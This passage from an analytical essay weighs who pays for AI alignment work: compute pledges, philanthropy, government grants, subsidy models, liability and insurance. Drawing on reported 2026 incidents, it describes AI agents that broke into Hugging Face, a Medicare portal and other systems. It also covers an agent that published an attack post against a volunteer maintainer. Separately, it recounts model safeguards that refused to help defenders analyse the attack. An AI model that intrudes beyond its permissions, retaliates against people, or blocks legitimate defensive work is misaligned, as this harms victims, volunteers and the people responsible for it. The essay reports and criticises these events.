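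Altman has since told the New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Whether a company keeps a promise of computing power depends on what its leaders want that year, unless someone outside the company can enforce it.

### What OpenAI moved in 2026

OpenAI's next large shift towards safety followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was moving resources to safety. According to thezvi, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath in an August 2026 interview that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to both alignment research and new monitoring systems.

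The shift reportedly came to 5–10% of OpenAI's computing. Constantin reports 20% for monitoring alone, but this probably means that monitors use 20% as much computing as the work they monitor. If monitored work took up between a quarter and half of OpenAI's computing, the monitors would use 5–10% of the total. This is only one way to reconcile the figures, and it leaves nothing for the alignment research that Altman also mentioned.

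The 20% of 2026 doesn't fulfil the 20% promise of 2023, because the two were for different work. The Superalignment team was supposed to find methods that would work on future systems, and it could have published them for everyone. Monitoring mostly protects OpenAI, and the people its agents might otherwise attack, from its current models. OpenAI had a strong private reason to pay for monitoring after July, so the spending is weak evidence of whether it would fund research that mainly benefits other people.

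### Anthropic's staff transfer

In November 2026, Anthropic committed to transferring staff. Dozens of technical staff moved first, according to Mathur, and the later group of more than 100 includes some senior technical leaders. Part of the transfer had already happened when Amodei announced it, so the promise was less likely to be broken unnoticed. Employees would also notice if 100 colleagues hadn't moved, but might not notice if a promised percentage of computing wasn't delivered.

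If each of the 100 costs $1 million a year (an invented figure, though senior AI researchers often earn more), the transfer is worth $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. The capability research these people would otherwise have done is probably worth more. The $100 million also excludes the chips they will use in their new jobs, which could cost more than their salaries.

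The 100 aren't all going to alignment. Amodei also lists security, monitoring and safeguards, and gives no breakdown. Mathur reports that Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security faults in its internal systems, and begun replacing other companies' software with its own. All of this makes theft harder, and some of it would be worth doing at an ordinary software company.

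### Why the accounts don't help

Public companies must report what they spend on research and development, but no accounting rule requires them to separate spending on safety from spending on capability. An outsider trying to separate the two would soon find projects that serve both purposes.

Some spending serves both safety and a company's commercial interests. Human-feedback training is one example. Another is a secure computing cluster, which protects models from both criminals who could misuse them and competitors. One of OpenAI's stated reasons for building an automated AI researcher is that it can also do alignment research. If the company spends $1 billion on such a system and uses it for alignment one day in ten, it could justify reporting $100 million, $1 billion or nothing as safety spending.

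A company could give up far more for safety than its accounts suggest. If Anthropic delays a model by six weeks, for example, it loses income it would have earned, but its accounts don't record the lost sales. A company could also make its safety spending look larger by classifying half of its product development as "safety".

A narrower definition would help. A company could report only the computing and staff time that it would not have used if it cared about nothing but its customers and its own security. This still requires judgement, but embedded evaluators with access to the computing logs could check it, and the results would at least be comparable from year to year. Companies have little reason to volunteer the figure, since a low number would embarrass them and a high one would worry shareholders.

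### Coefficient Giving

Outside the companies, Coefficient Giving probably matters more than all the other funders. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and said in September 2026 that it was on track for over $1 billion that year. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far in 2026.

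A grant can run for several years, so the amount committed in a year can differ from the amount spent. Besides alignment research, the total covers "fieldbuilding" (courses, fellowships and other ways of bringing people into the field) and "security", which includes protecting models from theft. The part that clearly pays for technical research is smaller. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, records a 2025 call for proposals of about $40 million across 21 research areas, an average of just under $2 million each, with more available for good applications.

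The field may not be able to absorb a near-tripling of funding in one year. At $300,000 per person, $1 billion would employ more than 3,000 researchers for a year, and there probably aren't 3,000 experienced alignment researchers looking for a grant. Coefficient Giving says that it puts results ahead of moving money when the two conflict. It would demonstrate this if it reported missing a spending target because the applications weren't good enough.

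Automation may increase the amount of alignment research that funders can buy. At the hourly costs in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment, $1 million would buy 250,000 hours of work by AI agents or about 6,700 hours by human researchers. A charity could afford a lot of this work on small models, but it still couldn't afford to train a frontier model.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has far more wealth than Coefficient Giving has ever spent, but it has so far given little of it to alignment. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held shares in the company worth about $130 billion. The nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. The planned spending of at least $1 billion is about 130 times as much.

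OpenAI's update divides that $1 billion among life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes, without saying how much each will get. Even the resilience money isn't reserved for alignment. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* says OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment. The Foundation still calls that work critical, but now considers it "only one part of the puzzle", alongside independent research, public infrastructure and new fields of expertise.

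That view is defensible, since a perfectly aligned model could still put people out of work or help a criminal its safeguards failed to catch. It also means that anyone who counts a headline figure of "$1 billion" as alignment funding could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Donors who own AI shares

Much of the money for AI safety now comes from the success of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and that staff have committed shares too (*Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount*). Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, owe their fortune to Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, builds frontier models. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

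The value of the Anthropic founders' pledge fell from about $160 billion to $104 billion in a fortnight. The founders own about 10% of the company. Its value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The fall in the pledge's value is more than 50 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. None of the pledge is reserved for alignment, and most of it will take years to reach recipients.

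Donations funded by shares in AI companies tie safety groups to the companies they study. A donor who held $10 billion of Anthropic shares and gave away 5% of their value each year would give $500 million a year. If a new law stopped frontier training and halved the share price, the donor would have $250 million a year less to give, and some of the groups that had argued for the law would lose their funding. Even without any threat from the donor, people who run a small research group may choose to study better monitoring rather than the case for a long halt, because they know where their money comes from.

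The same problem exists inside the OpenAI Foundation. It appoints the company's board and has the best legal right to stop OpenAI, but it would become poorer if slowing the company down cut the share price. A 10% fall would cost the Foundation about $13 billion, or 13 times its planned spending for the year.

Donors have several answers to the concern that they profit from AI companies. The simplest is to give up the personal gain, and Moskovitz reportedly moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025 for that reason. This removes his private interest in the share price, but the charity still has more to spend if Anthropic does well. According to IBTimes UK, Amodei says that people who create powerful AI should take responsibility for its effects. On that view, keeping the money would be worse than donating it.

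Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, is the best example of a shareholder who funds criticism. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, co-founded the institute that published it, and has helped to fund MIRI, which wants an international halt. He has acknowledged the conflict, saying he was glad of Anthropic's focus on safety but that backing it meant adding another developer. Tallinn is unusual, though, and the field shouldn't have to rely on having donors like him.

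Selling the shares would help more than any of these answers. A donor who swapped Anthropic stock for a broad index fund would have roughly the same amount to give even if one company did badly. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders can't yet sell freely because of limits that came with the listing, but once those end, keeping the shares will be a choice.

More donors will diversify alignment funding only if their money comes from different sources. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. That was more than double the previous year's amount. If the next few hundred million comes from Anthropic's newly rich employees, the field will depend more on AI shares even though it has more donors.

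### Governments

Governments still provide only a small share of the money for alignment research, though they are the usual remedy when a public good is underfunded, because they can tax everyone who benefits. The UK AI Security Institute, the best-funded public body of its kind, has a budget of about £66 million a year, roughly what Anthropic takes in in half a day.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the clearest example of public funding for alignment research itself. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and offers grants of up to £1 million, with computing power for some projects. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The average grant was therefore at most £450,000, enough to pay a few researchers to work on theory or small models for a year or two.

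Britain shares the cost with other backers, including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and several charities. OpenAI added £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. A common fund is a sensible way to address the public-good problem, since each company contributes to research that all of them can use. It also makes researchers more independent of the companies than a direct grant would, because the institute runs the fund. But this money, like the philanthropists', partly depends on the companies' goodwill.

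American and European bodies spend much less, mostly on testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, can spend up to $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year. The US National Science Foundation earlier ran a $20 million programme on safe machine learning, partly with money from Coefficient Giving. The European AI Office offered contractors about €9 million in 2025 to help it assess risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This money will help officials enforce the AI Act, but it funds the measurement of dangerous behaviour more than research into preventing it.

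Governments, like companies, are tempted to let others pay for alignment research, because a method funded by British taxpayers protects Americans and Chinese just as well. The United States has the most to gain from this research because it has most of the leading developers, but on these figures its dedicated centre has about a tenth of the British institute's budget.

### Cheaper computing for careful developers

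A government or charity with more money might subsidise the developers themselves, for instance by giving a careful company cheap computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled this in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* and found that it can easily go wrong.

In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Let *x* be the amount that it puts into performance and *y* the amount that it puts into safety. Its performance and safety are then

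*p* = *Bxᵝ* and *s* = *Ayᵅ*/*pᶿ*

where *A* and *B* measure how productive its spending is, and *α* and *β* how quickly more computing helps. The most important number is *θ*, which sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A high *θ* means a heavy alignment tax. A negative one means that better performance makes a system safer.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. Its chance of avoiding a disaster is *s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the odds of safety, so *s* = 4 means an 80% chance. The winner gets a prize of 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss. Jensen and colleagues tried two versions, one in which any developer can cause the disaster and another in which only the winner can.

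Cheaper computing for everybody makes disaster less likely only if *θ* is below *α*/*β*. The reason is easy to see if developers double both kinds of spending. The odds of safety then change by a factor of

2^(*α* − *θβ*)

With *α* and *β* both at 0.5 and an 80% chance of safety to begin with, doubling the computing gives these results:

| *θ* | Change in the odds of safety | New chance of safety |
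|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 19% | 83% |
| 1 | None | 80% |
| 2 | Down 29% | 74% |

When *θ* is high, performance grows faster than safety, and more expensive chips would make everyone safer. Nobody knows the value of *θ* for a frontier model. Training with human feedback has succeeded, which suggests that *θ* is low, but reasoning models lost accuracy in safety training, which suggests that it is high.

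The effect of subsidising a single developer depends on the size of the subsidy. A large enough subsidy makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can use its cheap computing for safety. A small subsidy can do harm unless *θ* is low. Rivals can still compete, so the favoured developer spends some of the subsidy on performance, and the others may cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues warn against judging moderate subsidies by what extreme ones would achieve.

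A safety budget could pay for only a moderate subsidy. Anthropic's first-year commitments are about 800 times the UK institute's budget. Computing suppliers are better placed to influence which developer wins, and Jensen and colleagues cite Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example of a cloud company favouring one developer. Google and Amazon supply Anthropic on a scale that no public body could match, but for commercial reasons.

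Even subsidising the most careful developer reduces risk only sometimes. Jensen and colleagues first define a careful developer as one that thinks safety is hard to achieve. Helping that developer is the right choice if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster and the developer's rival thinks safety is trivially easy. When their beliefs are closer, helping the careless one can be safer. If careful instead means having more to lose from a disaster, helping the less careful developer is often better. A lead relieves the pressure on that developer to cut corners, while its more cautious rival won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI differ in caution by much less than the extreme case requires, so the model doesn't clearly support subsidising Anthropic.

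These results are patterns found by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of input values, and they haven't been proved to hold in general. Developers in the model choose once, can't enter or leave the race, and gain nothing from performance except a better chance of winning. The result for very large subsidies depends on that last assumption, because a developer that also wanted powerful AI sooner might use its cheap chips to go faster.

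The model also treats computing as general-purpose, so its results give little reason to oppose grants for alignment research. Such grants raise *A*, the productivity of safety spending, for every developer that uses the research. Developers would still offset some of the benefit by cutting their own safety computing. In Jensen and colleagues' formulas, if *α* is 0.5, disaster is already unlikely, and performance stays the same, then a method that doubles *A* leads a developer to cut that computing by about 37%, and the odds of safety rise by 59% instead of doubling. That is still much better than the result a funder could count on from a moderate computing subsidy, and the funder doesn't need to trust the developer with the money.

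A funder could also attach conditions. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer gets cheap computing in return for a set level of safety. The funder would have to check how the developer used the chips, and would need the same breakdown of safety and capability spending that companies don't publish now.

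## Costs that fall on customers, workers and the public

The people who fund alignment work don't bear all of its costs. A hospital bears some of them when a developer withholds a useful model, and so does a worker who reads violent text all day to help train a filter. These are external costs, which fall on people other than those who carry out an activity. Doing too little alignment work also has external costs. In 2026, for example, a company's AI agents got into the computers of several other organisations.

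### Whether customers pay through prices

Alignment research costs the same however many customers a company has, so it gives the company no immediate reason to change its prices. A filter that runs on every request is different. Suppose that a company has no competitors, that it sells *a* − *bp* requests at a price of *p*, and that each request costs it *c*. Its most profitable price is

*p* = (*a*/*b* + *c*)/2

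so if the filter adds $1 to the cost, the price rises by 50 cents. A company whose close rivals don't use the filter can pass on even less. If a law made every company use it, competition would eventually push most of the cost into prices. Shareholders therefore tend to pay for voluntary safeguards, and customers for compulsory ones.

An efficient filter would add little to the prices customers pay. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI makes a 70% margin on computing, up from 52% a year earlier. If computing takes 30 cents of every dollar customers pay, a filter that adds 1% to computing costs would raise prices by 0.3% even if OpenAI passed on the full cost. On the same assumption, Anthropic's first classifiers, which added 23.7%, would have raised prices by about 7%. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter of 2026,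 according to Mowshowitz, so a new cost equal to 5% of revenue would take nearly half its operating profit.

Customers paid no visible safety surcharge in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20% less to use than GPT-6 Astra, even though OpenAI had expanded its monitoring that summer. The price might have fallen further without the monitoring, but checking this would require knowing what each model cost to run.

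### Refusals and withheld models

A refusal can harm a customer far more than a few per cent added to the bill. When Hugging Face began analysing the July attack, it sent its records to commercial frontier models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, according to the company's account, reported by The Stack. The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. In this case the industry's safeguards hindered the victim without stopping the attacker, because OpenAI had been testing its agents without the filters it puts on public models.

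Using its own computers also let Hugging Face avoid sending sensitive data to another company. It advises defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident", according to SC Media. A large technology company can do that, but a small clinic or a school probably can't.

Developers' main response is to offer approved security workers less restricted models, such as the GPT-5.4-Cyber listed in SecurityBrief Australia's *OpenAI stories*. This helps those who applied in advance, but not someone who discovers an intrusion and needs an answer before a company can check who they are.

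Withheld models create a similar divide. In June 2026 Anthropic extended its limited-access programme for Mythos to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026). Everyone else had to look for flaws in their systems with weaker tools, though they benefited if a chosen organisation fixed software they also used. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this kind within 6 to 12 months, possibly without similar safeguards, so the organisations left out had little time to prepare.

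### Labellers and testers

OpenAI needed people to read and label examples of toxic text so that it could build a filter for it. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had given this work to the outsourcing firm Sama, whose staff in Kenya read descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture. They took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said its rate also covered benefits, supervisors and other costs, and it said it offered counselling. The workers who spoke to the magazine said the job had scarred them and the counselling hadn't helped enough.

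Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid AI safety researchers $150 an hour in 2026 to propose alignment methods, at least 75 times what OpenAI's contractor Sama paid its staff. The jobs need different skills and the workers live in different countries, but the lower-paid job is more likely to injure the worker. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to content moderators in the United States who said that similar work had traumatised them. Sama's staff would find it harder to win compensation from OpenAI, because they worked abroad for a contractor.

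AI can take over some of this reading. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers largely on examples that other models had written, but more than 180 people still spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to defeat an early version. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a complete success, which nobody achieved. Testers who work for a prize can spend weeks on a problem and earn nothing, although they choose to take part and many want the practice or the reputation.

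### Lives and income lost to delay

The most serious objection to slowing AI is that people will die while they wait for its benefits. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei suggested that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen called deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, moving its whole timetable back by six weeks would lead to about 700,000 additional deaths. A six-week delay by one company would almost certainly lead to far fewer, because rivals would carry on, scientists would keep using existing models, and new drugs would still need years of trials. A six-week delay by the whole industry would come closer to the 700,000 figure.

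The calculation also has to include any disaster that the delay makes less likely. About 8 billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of human extinction by one in 12,000 would save as many lives, on average, as would be lost to the six-week delay. A ten-year halt would lead to 60 million deaths on the same assumptions, so it would have to lower the chance by 0.75 percentage points to offset them. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%. On that estimate, a ten-year halt would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it removed a tenth of the danger. On an estimate of 0.1%, it would lose more lives than it saved even if it removed all of the danger.

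The disagreement is mostly about how large the danger is and how quickly safety research would reduce it. Even if the same number of lives were at stake whether AI development sped up or slowed down, that wouldn't settle who should bear the risk. A patient with a year to live might reasonably prefer faster development, while a healthy 20-year-old with the same beliefs about AI might prefer to wait.

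Customers also lose from delay, though no company records the loss. If a new model would be worth $30 million a week more to its users than they paid for it (an invented figure), a six-week delay would deprive them of $180 million in value, on top of the developer's lost profit.

### Who paid after the 2026 incidents

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected and investigated the intrusion, largely with its own AI. OpenAI hadn't noticed what its agents were doing, and learned of the problem through Hugging Face's work.

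OpenAI's own investigation had then used 3 million hours of processor time by early August, which experts told Forlini was worth $4 million to $15 million, most likely about $7 million. Some or all of that computing may have come from OpenAI's existing research budget. The company also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, according to OpenAI (2026), and asked METR and Redwood Research to assess how the agents had behaved. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of that assessment, which covered roughly a week and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

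None of this reimbursed Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of the agents' actions and for $100 million of computing power for researchers and developers to build better defences. The $100 million was about 14 times the likely cost of OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI hadn't publicly agreed to either request by late July, when *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) described them.

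Australian public employees did much of the work of responding after an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal in June and viewed non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. The company had documented the incident by 12 August but didn't tell Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how the agency's security staff checked the report, worked overnight and strengthened the system. The government then set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review.

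OpenAI apologised and promised to set up its own Australian task force to help prevent future attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company also gave the affected bodies technical information. These measures are useful, but they don't pay for the overnight shifts, and OpenAI hasn't announced any compensation.

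The same pattern probably applies to many other victims. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of old records for more, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* quotes OpenAI as saying it notifies organisations so that each "can investigate and take appropriate action". If doing so cost 100 organisations $50,000 each (an invented figure), they would spend a total of $5 million. OpenAI could afford to repay that amount, since it spends as much on its own review in ten days.

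Volunteers and small projects are even less likely to be compensated. Moderators of a German wiki had to delete pages that OpenAI's agents had left there, and Fortune reports that OpenAI apparently didn't disclose the episode. In February 2026 an AI agent published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the open-source plotting library Matplotlib, because he had rejected its code. The post took up his time and damaged his reputation, though no intrusion was involved. The person running the agent was anonymous, so Shambaugh had nobody to seek compensation from.

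### Why partial liability leads to too little safety

If victims bear part of the harm, a developer that minimises its own costs will spend too little on preventing it. Suppose a disaster would cost $1,000 million, and a developer that spends *s* million dollars on safety leaves a probability of

0.1 · exp(−*s*/10)

that it will happen. With no safety spending, the chance is 10%. Every extra $10 million cuts it to about 37% of what it was. If the developer has to pay a share *k* of the loss, its total expected cost in millions of dollars is

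*s* + 100*k* · exp(−*s*/10)

It keeps spending until another dollar on safety saves it only a dollar of expected liability, which happens at

*s* = 10 ln(10*k*)

| Share of the loss the developer pays | Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $23 million | 1% | $10 million | $33 million |
| Half | $16 million | 2% | $20 million | $36 million |
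| A fifth | $7 million | 5% | $50 million | $57 million |
| A tenth or less | Nothing | 10% | $100 million | $100 million |

A developer liable for a fifth of the loss saves $16 million in safety spending but leaves society as a whole $24 million worse off. It makes this choice because it considers only its own costs, not because it is malicious or badly informed.

A developer can end up paying for only a small share of the harm it causes, even where the law makes it fully liable. If victims discover who harmed them only one time in five, full liability has the same effect on its spending as liability for a fifth of the loss. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it. A court could correct for this by awarding five times the loss in the cases that come to light, but very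 high damages would give developers a reason not to report harm.

A company also cannot pay more than it owns. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that covid would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Anthropic's value at the end of November 2026, about $1.3 trillion, was 8% of that, and its shares would be worth much less if its model caused a pandemic. In the example, a developer that could pay only 8% of the damage would spend nothing on safety. Real developers spend a good deal, because they also want to keep their customers and staff, and because their managers would live through the disaster too. No court had ordered OpenAI to use more of its computing to improve alignment, but Kwon told the inquiry that the share had risen to a "low double-digit percentage".

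### Lawsuits

Liability suits most reliably return costs to developers when the victims are identifiable and the harm is easy to value. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. American copyright law lets a court award a sum for each work without proof of what the author lost, and the settlement came to about $3,000 a book. Services Australia has no similar way to value the harm from an agent that entered a portal without damaging it.

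Injury lawsuits can also change what a company does. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. OpenAI may already have been working on the controls, but the timing suggests that the lawsuit at least sped up their release.

The 2026 incidents have so far led to more official demands than claims for money. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published a letter in which the attorneys general of 15 states told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. They asked it to preserve its records and stop the kind of test that had led to the attack, but didn't claim damages. Australia is considering whether anyone committed a crime. A crime may be hard to prove, because computer crime laws usually require intent, and nobody at OpenAI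 seems to have told the agents to break in.

A lawsuit after a catastrophe could come too late to compensate anybody. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts should instead award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose an incident does $10 million of harm, and incidents like it carry a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that catastrophe is $100 million, so a court would add $100 million to the damages. This would give developers a reason to take near misses seriously while they could still pay. However, courts would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and experts acting in good faith might differ by a factor of a thousand.

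### Insurance

An insurer can charge a developer for risk before anyone is hurt. If the loss in the spending example is treated as a yearly risk, a fair premium for covering all of it would be $50 million a year for a developer that spent $7 million on safety, and $10 million for one that spent $23 million. The developer would choose to spend the $23 million, but only if the insurer can check the spending. If it can't, the premium doesn't fall when the developer takes more care, so a fully insured developer has no financial reason to be careful.

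Insurers don't currently want to cover the largest risks. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". It also said it might be unable to buy some kinds of AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all. OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by late 2025, according to people cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That is a fifth of Anthropic's settlement with authors. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to cover its own losses, which would keep the cost inside the company but give outsiders no reason to inspect the company.

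Businesses that use AI are losing insurance cover too. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states. Special AI policies fill some of the gap, but some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems the customer can't explain. Those terms would rule out most uses of a frontier model. Cyber insurance usually excludes bodily injury, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, so a hospital whose AI agent hurt a patient might get no payout from either kind of policy.

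Insurers also excluded cyber risks at first and later sold special policies for them, so cover for ordinary AI accidents will probably improve. Catastrophes are harder to insure because one could hit every policyholder at once. American nuclear operators deal with this through a shared pool of about $16 billion, and the law limits what they owe beyond that. AI developers could form a similar pool, but the public would still bear any losses above the limit.

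### Paid audits and fines

A developer pays for an audit whether or not anything goes wrong. Frontier developers don't publish what their audits cost. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system for high-risk AI, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. An audit of a frontier developer would cost far more, but still very little compared with its computing bill. The company has more to lose from what the auditor might find than from the fee. A company can reduce that risk by choosing the questions, as OpenAI did when it limited the Hugging Face review.

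The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic could face a fine of about $2 billion. If a developer expected to pay that amount after one disaster in ten, the fine would have the same effect as liability for a fifth of the loss in the spending example. California's limit is $1 million per violation, which is less than eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Both fines go to public budgets, so they don't compensate victims.

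### Whether the burdens favour large companies

Other laws provide good evidence that fixed costs such as audits weigh more heavily on small companies. After the United States tightened its rules on company accounts in 2002, the Government Accountability Office found that the smallest listed companies to comply paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while the largest paid 13 cents. When Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used fewer outside technology suppliers and that the market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared and that the rate of new apps halved. Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data.

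The evidence applies only partly to AI, because those laws covered many small businesses, while California reserves its fullest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A European fine could be harsher on a small developer. A maximum fine of €15 million would be 15% of the revenue of a company earning €100 million, although officials have to keep the fine proportionate.

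Liability can favour the small developer instead. A company with $100 million in assets can lose no more than that, however large the disaster. In the spending example, it would spend nothing on safety and pay a tenth of the loss, while a richer rival would spend $23 million on safety. Compulsory insurance would remove that advantage, but it would also shut out any developer that couldn't find an insurer, and for catastrophic risks that might include the largest developers.
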